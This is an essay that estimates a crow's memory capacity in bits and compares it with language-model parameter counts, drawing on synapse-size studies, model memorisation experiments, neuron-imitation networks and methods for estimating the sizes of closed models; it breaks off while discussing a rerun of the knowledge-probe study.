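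Bartol and colleagues used the size of a synapse as a measure of its strength, since the two are closely related. They reconstructed a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus from electron microscope images and looked for axons that contacted the same dendrite twice. The two synapses in each pair have received the same signals on both sides, so if learning set their sizes perfectly, the sizes would match. Any mismatch shows how imprecise the process is.

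The team measured the head of each spine, where the synapse sits. Across 17 pairs from three rats, the typical difference in size within a pair, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), was 0.083. The figure was 0.39 when one axon contacted two different dendrites, which usually belonged to different cells. Those spine heads were no more alike in size than random pairs.

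The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. To find how many distinct sizes fit into this range, Bartol and colleagues spaced the sizes so that an observer could tell neighbouring ones apart 69% of the time, a common standard in studies of perception. Each size then has to be about 17% larger than the last:

- Step between sizes: 1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015 = 1.17
- Number of sizes: log 60 ÷ log 1.17 ≈ 26
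- Information: log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits

The 69% standard is lenient, since guessing would be right half the time. But a stricter standard of 76% changes the result very little, giving 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

The Salk Institute's estimate that the human brain can store a petabyte came from this work, but it looks high even on the study's own figure of 4.7 bits per synapse. Storing a petabyte would take 1,700 trillion synapses, and the usual range for a human is 100 to 1,000 trillion. With 100 trillion, the total would be 59 terabytes.

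Some of the same researchers later revised the analysis in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They sorted 288 spine heads from the same block into non-overlapping bins, each as wide as the typical difference within a pair, which gave 24 sizes. If all 24 were equally common, a synapse would hold 4.59 bits. Some were more common than others, which makes a synapse's size easier to guess and lowers the figure to 4.1 bits.

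The new method is less sensitive to unusual synapses. When Samavat and colleagues added one very large spine head from an earlier study, the old method's count rose from 26 sizes to 39, while the new method's rose from 24 to 25. The bin width still depends on only ten pairs, and the standard error on the 24 sizes is 5.4. This uncertainty has a smaller effect on the number of bits, which grows with the logarithm of the number of sizes. Nineteen sizes would give 4.2 bits, and 29 would give 4.9.

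Applying these numbers to a crow is more speculative, because they come from one region of the rat brain. Samavat and colleagues point out that the number of distinguishable strengths differs between regions and changes with the synapses' past activity. The numbers also cover only synapses on spines. Bartol and colleagues left out 20 synapses directly on a dendrite's shaft, where many inhibitory synapses sit. More than half of the synapses on the zebra finch's song-timing cells are inhibitory.

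### How many bits a parameter can hold

Researchers can measure how much a language model stores by training it on a known amount of information and checking how much it can reproduce. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) did this with invented biographies. A program gave each fictional person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, plus a work city determined by the employer, and wrote these up as short English texts. Because the choices were random, no model could work them out from general knowledge.

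A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes 16 bits and a university drawn from 300 takes 8. All the facts about one person take about 48 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes on up to 20 million people and found that the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their size or shape. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can hold the facts about roughly four million people. The models could also use this knowledge to answer questions such as when a person was born.

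Models needed to see each fact 1,000 times during training to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, models stored only a twentieth as much about facts they had seen 100 times, although adding a marker at the start of the useful passages reduced the loss to a factor of two. A model trained on the web sees many facts only rarely and among a lot of junk, so 2 bits is closer to a best case than an average.

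Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models. One with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet an ordinary model of the same total size stored just 1.3 times as much. This supports comparing storage by total parameters. It is also why *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) could use obscure factual questions to estimate the sizes of models whose makers don't disclose them.

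In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on meaningless strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits, so each string takes 704. After training, they calculated how many fewer bits were needed to encode the strings with the model's help, and counted that saving as memorised. The models memorised small sets of strings completely, but past a certain point the total memorised stopped rising however many strings the team added. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

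On average, the models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, since training may not find the best possible weights. The figure is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits because they counted facts in English text, while Morris and colleagues counted any reduction in the bits needed to encode a random string. The task can make an even larger difference. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar test in which transformers memorising random labels held only about 0.78 bits per parameter.

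### Distinguishable sizes and recovered facts

The 4.7 bits for a synapse and the 2 to 3.6 bits for a parameter measure different things. Bartol and colleagues counted the states a synapse can be in, without knowing what the rat had learned or whether its brain could use a 17% difference in size. Allen-Zhu and Li counted the bits they could recover from a working model. The model's equivalent of the synapse figure is the number of bits a computer uses to store each weight, often 16. Morris and colleagues recovered less than a quarter of that from their models.

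Measuring a crow's memory the way researchers measure a model's would mean teaching it random facts until it could learn no more, then testing it on all of them. Theorists have come closer with simulated networks. In *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014) calculated, in bits per synapse, how many patterns of activity a network can store and retrieve when each synapse has only two strengths. Morris and colleagues cite a theoretical maximum of 2 bits per weight for the simplest networks, which have a single layer of adjustable weights. If this limit applied to a brain, a synapse whose range of sizes could encode 4.7 bits would contribute at most 2 bits of recoverable memory.

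Even then, multiplying bits per synapse by the number of synapses may give the wrong total. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* analyses a standard mathematical model of memory and finds synergy between synapses, meaning that a group can carry information that its members do not carry individually.

### How few bits a weight needs

A 16-bit number can take up to 65,536 values, but a weight can work with far fewer. In MXFP4, a widely used 4-bit format, each weight is stored as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Each block of 32 weights also shares an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight. Within a block, a weight can take 15 distinct values, fewer than the 24 to 26 sizes of the rat's synapses.

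In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using a similar 4-bit format for most of its calculations. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for a version trained in 8 bits. The gap was larger on coding, at 56.7% against 59.5%. NVIDIA kept 16% of the model's main layers at 16 bits, because training failed when all of them used 4 bits. The training program also kept a 32-bit copy of the weights, because a single training step usually changes a weight by much less than the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values. A network may therefore need more precision while it is learning than afterwards. Something similar could be true of synapses, and Samavat and colleagues note that chemical and structural changes might store information beyond what a spine's size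 shows.

Companies now release large models in this form. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's 4-bit release. All three store their experts in 4 bits and most other parts in 8 or 16. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek still used 4-bit experts in the later V4.1-Flash, one of the models tested in *VR-SparseQuant* (2026).

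Good test scores do not prove that a 4-bit weight stores as much as a 16-bit one. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) repeated the biography experiment with small models trained at different precisions. The table shows their results for models of about 25 million parameters, using the better of two training schedules in each case. Ternary weights can take only three values.

| Weight format | Bits per weight | Bits of facts stored per parameter | Share of the available bits |
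|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 1.72 | 11% |
| 8-bit | 8 | 1.68 | 21% |
| 4-bit | 4 | 1.23 | 31% |
| 3-bit | 3 | 0.90 | 30% |
| Ternary | 1.58 | 0.41 | 26% |

The last column is approximate because the low-precision models used 4-bit weights in their first and last layers, regardless of the format of the other layers. Going from 16 bits to 8 loses almost none of the stored facts, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li. Going to 4 bits loses over a quarter of them, but gives the most stored facts per bit.

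These results depend on training the model at low precision from the start. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead rounded finished models to 4 bits, storage fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. Paudel and Sheshappanavar did the same with their own models and found less than 0.2 bits per parameter at 4 bits, and no measurable storage at 3 bits or below.

The ternary figure may understate what such weights can hold. Under the standard training schedule, the ternary models first learned the biographies, then lost most of their measured knowledge, ending at 0.155 bits. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the collapse to the birth month, which the models never learned to predict. The weights for the twelve months kept growing, while predictions of most other details stayed as good as before. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the models actually lost. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict*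 (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that larger models with weights of 2 bits or fewer need more training text before they stop improving.

Theory suggests that synapses with only a few possible strengths need not seriously handicap a brain either. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) studied synapses with a limited number of states, where new memories automatically overwrite old ones. When the number of synapses per neuron was below a certain limit, comparable to the numbers found in biology, these synapses could store about as much as synapses with unlimited precision.

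### The crow and the model in bits

With roughly 4 trillion synapses in its telencephalon, a crow can be set against models of 1 and 10 trillion parameters.

| What is counted | Bits each | Total bits | Terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow, 4 trillion synapses, Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 | 18.8 trillion | 2.4 |
| Crow, 4 trillion synapses, Samavat and colleagues | 4.1 | 16.4 trillion | 2.1 |
| Model, 1 trillion parameters, facts | 2 | 2 trillion | 0.25 |
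| Model, 1 trillion parameters, random strings | 3.6 | 3.6 trillion | 0.45 |
| Model, 1 trillion parameters, as 4-bit weights | 4.25 | 4.25 trillion | 0.5 |
| Model, 10 trillion parameters, facts | 2 | 20 trillion | 2.5 |
| Model, 10 trillion parameters, random strings | 3.6 | 36 trillion | 4.5 |
| Model, 10 trillion parameters, as 4-bit weights | 4.25 | 42.5 trillion | 5.3 |

At 4.7 bits per synapse, the crow has five to nine times the storage of the smaller model. It has about as much as the larger model if a parameter holds 2 bits, and about half as much if a parameter holds 3.6. The crow's storage therefore matches that of a model with 5 to 9 trillion parameters. This is surprisingly close to the 10 trillion in the Hacker News comment, but the comparison favours the crow, because it sets everything a synapse might hold against what has been shown to be retrievable from a model.

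It is fairer to compare the number of states a synapse can take with the number a weight can take. A synapse with 4.7 bits is then worth 1.1 of a model's 4-bit weights, and the crow matches a model with 4.4 trillion parameters. One could also compare recovered information by assuming that a brain recovers 31% of its available bits, as Paudel and Sheshappanavar's 4-bit models do. Each synapse would then contribute about 1.5 bits, and the crow would match a model with 3 trillion parameters at 2 bits each. That assumption is a guess, but both results are close to the one-to-one rule.

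Wiring could change the result more than any of this. Adding 9 bits per synapse to record which neuron it connects to brings the crow's total to about 55 trillion bits, or 13 trillion 4-bit parameters, which is more than the larger model has. The full 9 bits count only if learning determines every connection, so wiring's true contribution could be anywhere from zero to 9 bits per synapse. If the crow has 1.6 trillion synapses, the low end of the estimates from finches, every total for it would be 60% lower.

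## How many parameters would it take to imitate one neuron?

The one-to-one rule assumes a neuron multiplies each input by a strength and adds up the results, as the units in the toy network did. Real neurons do more, because the effect of one synapse depends on the activity of neighbouring synapses. If imitating a neuron takes far more parameters than the neuron has synapses, counting synapses could badly understate the number of parameters needed to imitate a crow's brain. Researchers have built networks to imitate a simulated rat neuron. Their first successful network had about 10 million parameters, and a later one had 5,329.

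A neuron's dendrites branch like a tree, with synapses all along the branches. Many excitatory synapses have NMDA receptors, which let much more current through when the voltage around them is already high. Several synapses that are active together on one branch can therefore have a larger effect than the same number scattered across the tree.

Suppose a cell has inputs A and B on one branch and C and D on another, and a branch sends a strong signal only when both of its inputs are active. The cell fires for A with B and for C with D, but not for A with C or B with D. No weighted sum with a threshold can do this. The weights of A and B must together reach the threshold, and so must those of C and D, so all four must add up to at least twice the threshold. But the pairs A with C and B with D must each stay below the threshold, so the same four weights must add up to less than twice the threshold.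 A network with one middle unit for each branch can reproduce this behavior. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that predicting the output of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, takes a network with at least two layers, one for the branches and one for the cell body.

Dendrites can also respond to the order of their inputs. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, simulated one branch with nine synapses and found that a network with four middle units could imitate it. One of the four units responded most strongly when the synapses were active in sequence from the tip of the branch towards the cell body.

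### Training a network to copy a rat neuron

The same three neuroscientists studied the single branch, a simplified case, after they had copied a whole cell. They published the final version of the study in 2021, and *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) reprints it. Nobody can record every input and output of a living neuron, so the team copied an existing computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The simulation divides the dendrites into 639 segments and calculates the currents through 12 kinds of ion channel.

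1. The team gave each segment one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, or 1,278 inputs in all, and sent random spikes to them. At its busiest, this input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses receiving one spike a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses receiving four.
2. They ran the simulation for more than 200 hours of the cell's time and recorded its spikes and voltage in every millisecond.
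3. They trained artificial networks to predict, from the recent inputs alone, whether the cell would spike in a given millisecond and what its voltage would be.
4. They tested the networks on inputs they had not used in training.

The first network to succeed had seven layers of 128 units and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. It explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell's voltage. The team scored its spike predictions by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without. This network scored 0.9911, where guessing would score 0.5. The team set a pass mark of 0.9910 and trained 75 networks of different sizes on the full cell. Those that passed had five to eight layers.

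When the team removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with a single layer of 128 units passed, so the need for a deep network comes mainly from these receptors. The cell's shape matters too, because the cell became easier to imitate when the team confined the synapses to smaller parts of the dendritic tree.

Seven layers of 128 units contain 896 units in total. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) reported a similar size, about 1,000 artificial neurons, for most of the successful networks. London warned there that this does not make a biological neuron exactly 1,000 times as complex. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist who did not work on the study, pointed out that it compares one model with another, and that a real neuron may do things the simulation leaves out.

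The number of layers also depends on the score required to pass. In the 2020 version, Beniaguev and colleagues reported that a one-layer network scored 0.9769 on the full cell, which fails but looks close to passing. The cell spiked only about once a second, so about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds had no spike, and many of those are easy to predict. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, found that this kind of score, based on AUC, can miss real differences. They simulated a cell from the hippocampus and tried to predict its spikes from its voltage, with and without the small, fast spikes that arise in its dendrites. Other measures showed that including the dendritic spikes greatly improved the predicted timing, but the AUC-type score did not reflect this. A simple two-layer model explained 96% of the variance in the cell's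 voltage, and most of its error came from the effect of those fast spikes.

### Copying the same cell with 5,329 parameters

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) puts the original network at about 10 million parameters. Much of that size comes from the network's lack of memory, which means each unit in its first layer needs a separate weight for every input in every millisecond it looks back on. The one-layer network for the cell without NMDA receptors, which looked back 43 milliseconds, needs 1,278 inputs × 43 milliseconds × 128 units, or about 7 million weights. Removing the receptors therefore cut the parameters by only about 30%, although it removed almost all of the network's depth.

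Imitating a neuron this way can take many more parameters than necessary. In the same study, Beniaguev and colleagues first copied a very simple model neuron that adds up its inputs, lets the total fade, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The neuron had 100 synapses, and the copy used one weight per synapse for each of the previous 80 milliseconds, or 8,000 weights in all. A program could do the same job with 100 weights and a handful of other numbers by keeping a running total and multiplying it by 0.95 every millisecond.

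Spieler and colleagues built such running totals into their Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron. It has a set of memory units, each of which fades at its own rate, and a small network that combines the inputs with the current memories to calculate an update. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), which uses the same kind of neuron, gives the rule for each memory unit as

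new memory = λ × old memory + (1 − λ) × update, where λ = e^(−Δt/τ).

Here Δt is the time step and τ sets how slowly the memory fades. With a τ of 25 milliseconds, a memory that receives no update keeps 96% of its value after one millisecond and 37% after 25.

The ELM neuron passed the test with about 53,000 parameters. An LSTM, an older type of network with a memory, needed 266,000. Spieler and colleagues then added up neighbouring inputs along simulated branches before passing them to the small network, which reduced the total to 8,104 parameters. A version with 5,329 parameters still scored above 0.9915. Adding up inputs this way works only if the network has information about which synapses are neighbours, and performance fell when the team ignored the real arrangement.

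The cell was the same throughout, so the drop from 10 million to 5,329 parameters is entirely due to better ways of copying it. Beniaguev and colleagues had warned in 2020 that the size of their network was only an upper limit, since their training might have missed a smaller one. The figure of 5,329 is also only an upper limit. However, some of the complexity does belong to the cell. Spieler and colleagues needed 10 to 20 memory units for an accurate copy, and accuracy fell sharply when they simplified how the inputs were combined.

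More recent work has mostly tried to make copies faster or more realistic, with less focus on minimizing parameters. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) combines a simulated cell body with a small network that stands in for the dendrites. This hybrid closely matches the voltage of a detailed hippocampal neuron simulation and runs up to 10 times faster. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) describes a model of two types of inhibitory neuron. The model learns the range of responses a cell might give to a current, whereas most earlier copies predict only one response.

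### Should the crow's count be multiplied?

A carrion crow has about 820 million neurons in its telencephalon. If each needed its own copy of one of these networks, the totals would be as follows.

| Network that copies the neuron | Parameters per neuron | Total for the crow |
|---|---|---|
| Seven layers, Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10 million | 8,200 trillion |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 218 trillion |
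| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 43 trillion |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,104 | 6.6 trillion |
| Smallest ELM neuron with branches | 5,329 | 4.4 trillion |
| One parameter per synapse | about 4,680 | 3.8 trillion |

The bottom two rows are close, but the comparison is a little unfair because the simulated rat cell had only 1,278 inputs. The smallest ELM neuron has 45 branches with 65 inputs each. The branches overlap, so many inputs count more than once. It therefore has 2,925 input weights and about 2,400 other parameters. A crow neuron with 4,700 synapses and 2,400 other parameters would have 7,100 parameters, and the telencephalon would have 5.8 trillion, or 1.5 times its synapse count.

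Even 1.5 may be too high, because neurons of the same type could share most of those extra parameters. Beniaguev and colleagues argued in 2020 that when a neuron learns, only the input layer of its artificial copy should change. The deeper layers describe how that type of cell works, so their weights stay fixed. Beniaguev estimates that an animal's brain has several hundred types of neuron. If a crow had 500 types and each needed 10 million parameters of its own, they would add 5 billion to its total, or about 0.1%.

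Sharing works less well if experience also changes the dendrites. Spieler and colleagues note that the ELM neuron probably relies on kinds of learning beyond changes in synapses, and that neuroscientists still disagree about how much of this happens in real cells. The Transmitter's *Not playing around* makes a similar point about brains, which have adjustable thresholds and signalling speeds as well as connections. But these extras add much to the parameter count only if there are many of them. One learned threshold per neuron adds a single parameter to 4,700, and one learned strength for each of 45 branches adds about 1%. Only something that learning sets separately at each synapse, such as a delay, could double the count.

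The position of a synapse might be one such thing. In the branch version of the ELM neuron, the relevant position is the branch an input is on. Choosing one of 45 branches takes 5.5 bits, slightly more than the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues estimated for a synapse's strength. But as with the rest of the brain's wiring, nobody knows how much of this a crow learns.

Doing a neuron's job could take far fewer parameters than imitating it. Ditz, Fechner and Nieder (2022), in *Cell-type specific pallial circuits shape categorical tuning responses in the crow telencephalon*, analysed recordings from crows that had to remember how many dots they had seen. About 30% of the neurons responded selectively to number. One might fire most for two dots, for example, and another for thirty. To imitate such a cell, a network would have to reproduce its spikes to the millisecond, even for random inputs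 that the crow might never receive, whereas to do the cell's job it would only need to respond strongly to the right number of dots.

To reproduce a model's arithmetic exactly, a brain would also need an enormous number of neurons for each unit, because synapses are noisy. Nobody would conclude from this that one unit is equivalent to that many neurons.

The best argument for multiplying is that complex units may do more with the same number of parameters. In one test by Spieler and colleagues, a program reads an image of about 16,000 pixels, one pixel at a time, and decides whether a path connects two dots. A single ELM neuron with 150 memory units and about 100,000 parameters got 77% right, while a standard transformer failed to learn the task. Two larger networks designed for long sequences scored 88% and 98%. Spieler and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about living neurons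 from this, since the ELM neuron was much larger than the one that copied the rat cell and they trained it by a method that brains probably don't use.

In 2021, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Quanta Magazine that it was an open question whether AI would benefit from more complex units. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, have since tested this with networks of ELM neurons that predict the next character in Wikipedia text. With a fixed number of parameters, a network can have many simple neurons or fewer complex ones, and networks between these extremes performed best. When the researchers quadrupled the number of parameters, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each.

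This is decent evidence that very simple units are not always the best use of parameters. It can't be used to convert crow neurons into language model units, because all the main results are for ELM neurons in fairly small networks. The comparison also counts the parameters inside each neuron, so the totals already include the complex neurons' extra parameters. A transformer can also combine simple units into something like a branched neuron, as in the example with inputs A to D. For the crow, a multiplier between 1 and 1.5 is therefore much easier to defend than one in the thousands, at least if the rat simulation is a reasonable guide to the crow's neurons.

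### The dendrites of birds

Bird neurons are generally smaller than the mammalian cells in these studies, and smaller cells may be easier to imitate. One can test this in mammals by using the same network to copy different cells and comparing how well it does. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in *FCI neuron TCNs*, did this for 24 simulated neurons, using a network with three layers of 128 units. They turned the AUC into a Functional Complexity Index:

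FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ log₁₀(100)

The index is 0.5 for a neuron that the network imitates with an AUC of 0.99, and 1 for a neuron that is harder to imitate, with an AUC of 0.9.

Human pyramidal neurons are harder to imitate than rat ones. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* attributes this to their larger, more complex dendrites and to NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage. PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* reports that giving the simulated cells human-like synapses was enough to make them significantly more complex.

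According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, the dendrites of a pyramidal neuron in the upper layers of human cortex have an average total length of 11.6 millimetres, compared with 5.5 in rodents. The song-timing neurons that Kornfeld and colleagues measured in zebra finches have only about 3.2 millimetres of dendrite. Crow neurons are also tightly packed, which leaves little room for large dendrites. If size has the same effect in birds as in mammals, a typical crow neuron should be easier to imitate than the rat neuron.

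But size is only part of the explanation, and a small cell with steep NMDA receptors could still be complex. Crow neurons also differ from rat neurons in more than size. Ditz and colleagues cite evidence that the excitatory and inhibitory neurons of a bird's pallium belong to classes with no counterpart in the mammalian cortex. They sorted the 1,136 crow neurons they recorded into two broad groups by spike duration. About 81% had long spikes and were probably excitatory cells that send signals to other regions, while the rest were probably local inhibitory cells. The electrodes were outside the cells and detected only their spikes, so the recordings don't show how the dendrites combined the inputs.

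## How many parameters do the largest language models have?

The largest of the leading models with published sizes has 2.8 trillion parameters. If one parameter counts as one synapse, that is within the range for a carrion crow, whose telencephalon probably has between 1.6 and 3.9 trillion synapses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the sizes of their best models secret, and nobody seems to have a source for the claim that Claude Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. Outsiders can estimate a hidden size from a model's price and speed, or from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly, but either method can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

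### Models with published sizes

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and count them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and reports that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which the company rounds up to "3T-class" in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

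The table compares it with its predecessor Kimi K3, the two DeepSeek-V4 models, Amazon's Ergo (the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison), and an older Moonshot model. The figures come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, DeepSeek's model card, Raschka's label for Ergo, and *Kimi K2* (2025).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion, if unchanged from Kimi K3 | 3.7% |
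| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |

All six are mixture-of-experts models, and they use a much smaller share of their parameters for each token than the one in eight that the LessWrong post on model growth assumed.

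Kimi K3's model card has enough detail to show where the parameters are. The model has 93 layers, and 92 of them contain 896 experts each. If an expert consists of three tables of weights, as is usual in this design, and each table is 3,584 by 3,072, the arithmetic is:

- One expert: 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 33 million parameters
- All experts: 33 million × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.72 trillion
- The 16 experts per layer chosen for one token: 33 million × 16 × 92 ≈ 49 billion

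The experts make up about 97% of the total but less than half of the 104 billion active parameters. The other 55 billion or so are in parts that run for every token, such as the attention layers, which let the model draw on earlier text.

An early estimate seems to have missed this. Before Moonshot published the weights, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated 50 billion active parameters. That is exactly 16/896 of 2.8 trillion, so whoever made the estimate probably multiplied the total parameter count by the share of experts in use. The true number was twice as high, even though the total and the number of experts were already public, and outsiders have neither figure for closed models.

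### The 10 trillion figure for Claude Mythos

Trade news sites, vendors and aggregators have repeated the claim that Claude Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, but no estimate from an established research group seems to support it.

The number had already come up in estimates unrelated to Mythos, which may have made it sound familiar. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, extrapolated the growth of OpenAI's models to the end of 2024 and got close to 10 trillion parameters. In April 2026, the first version of Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion, and people shared the result on Twitter.

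Ten trillion parameters would be modest if models had kept growing at the rate in Erdil's calculation. OpenAI's models grew tenfold, from 175 billion to 1.8 trillion parameters, in the two years and nine months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. At that rate, they would have reached about 8 trillion by December 2024 and 27 trillion by the middle of 2026. Erdil argued, however, that this trend had ended in 2023, and that the best models of 2024 were probably about a tenth the size of GPT-4.

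Erdil gave several reasons for this. After ChatGPT became popular, companies were spending so much on running their models that training a smaller one for longer saved money overall. They had also learned to train small models on the output of large ones, and new research had shown that earlier models had too many parameters for the amount of text they learned from. A newer and better model is therefore not necessarily bigger, and Mythos's position as Anthropic's most capable model is only weak evidence of its size.

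Erdil expected models to stop shrinking. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. He thought a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost around $3,000 per million tokens of output, and guessed that most customers would be better served by one with 1 to 10 trillion that spends longer reasoning. A Mythos with 10 trillion parameters would be at the top of that range.

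Open-weight models show that this level of performance does not require 10 trillion parameters. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a Mythos-class model. About six months later, Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, reached Fable 5's score on the index that Raschka used, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the newer Fable 5.1 after 64 days. These results don't show how many parameters Anthropic used, since later developers can often match a model's performance with fewer.

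### Working back from price and speed

The price of a language model gives a clue to its size, because companies pay for chips by the hour and a chip produces fewer tokens per hour when it runs a larger model. Erdil, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, assumed that an NVIDIA H200 chip costs $3 an hour. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, so each chip had to produce at least 300,000 tokens an hour, or 83 a second across all users, to cover that cost. At the original GPT-4's price of $60 per million, 14 tokens a second would have been enough.

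Speed is a second clue to a model's size. For every new token, the chips have to read the active weights from memory, which limits how fast a large model can answer any one user. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second for each user, while GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4, produced at most 55.

Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model to calculate which combinations of price and speed were possible for GPT-4 and for hypothetical smaller versions of it. GPT-4o's price and speed seemed to match a version about an eighth of the size, so he estimated that it had around 200 billion parameters, and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at 60 tokens a second, and cost more, at $15, so he guessed that it had 400 billion.

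One weakness of estimating a model's size from its price is that outsiders don't know the company's profit margin, so they can't tell whether a high price reflects a large model or a large markup. The estimate for GPT-4o also depends on GPT-4 having 1.8 trillion parameters, a rumour that OpenAI has not confirmed. If that figure is wrong, the estimate for GPT-4o is wrong by the same proportion.

A more serious problem for a comparison with synapses is that price and speed depend heavily on the number of active parameters, so using them to estimate the total requires a guess about how many experts are idle. Even a correct estimate of 50 billion active parameters would imply a total of 1 trillion at Ergo's ratio of total to active parameters, or 1.6 trillion at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The range for closed models could be even wider.

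### Counting obscure facts

Li's method estimates a model's size from the obscure facts it can recall rather than from prices. The year a small museum opened can't be worked out by reasoning, so a model that can recall it must have stored it. Since each parameter can hold only a few bits, the number of such facts a model can recall sets a lower limit on its size.

Li compiled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The easiest tier includes naming the capital of Norway, and the hardest includes naming the country that contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada). To sort the questions, Li tried them on six models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly, and questions that none of the six answered correctly went into the seventh tier.

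In the revised version of the paper, Li then tested 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a line to their scores:

share correct = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Every tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, one runs the formula backwards. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly, averaged over the tiers:

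- (0.826 − 0.242) ÷ 0.159 = 3.67
- 10^3.67 ≈ 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion parameters

Because the line rises so slowly, a small error in the score changes the size estimate a lot. An error of one percentage point changes it by 16%, and an error of eight points changes it by a factor of 3.2. Li's margin of error is also a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which gives GPT-5.5 a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

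Li checked the method by leaving out each open-weight model in turn, refitting the line to the rest and predicting the size of the one left out. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the real size, and 86% were within a factor of three. Some were far off, such as about 490 billion parameters for NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B, seven times its real size, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

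### From 9.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion

The first version of the paper used a different scoring rule, which gave one point for a correct answer, zero for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer. According to the paper's text, a model's average for a tier could be negative, but Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) reran the study in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that the code raised every negative average to zero.

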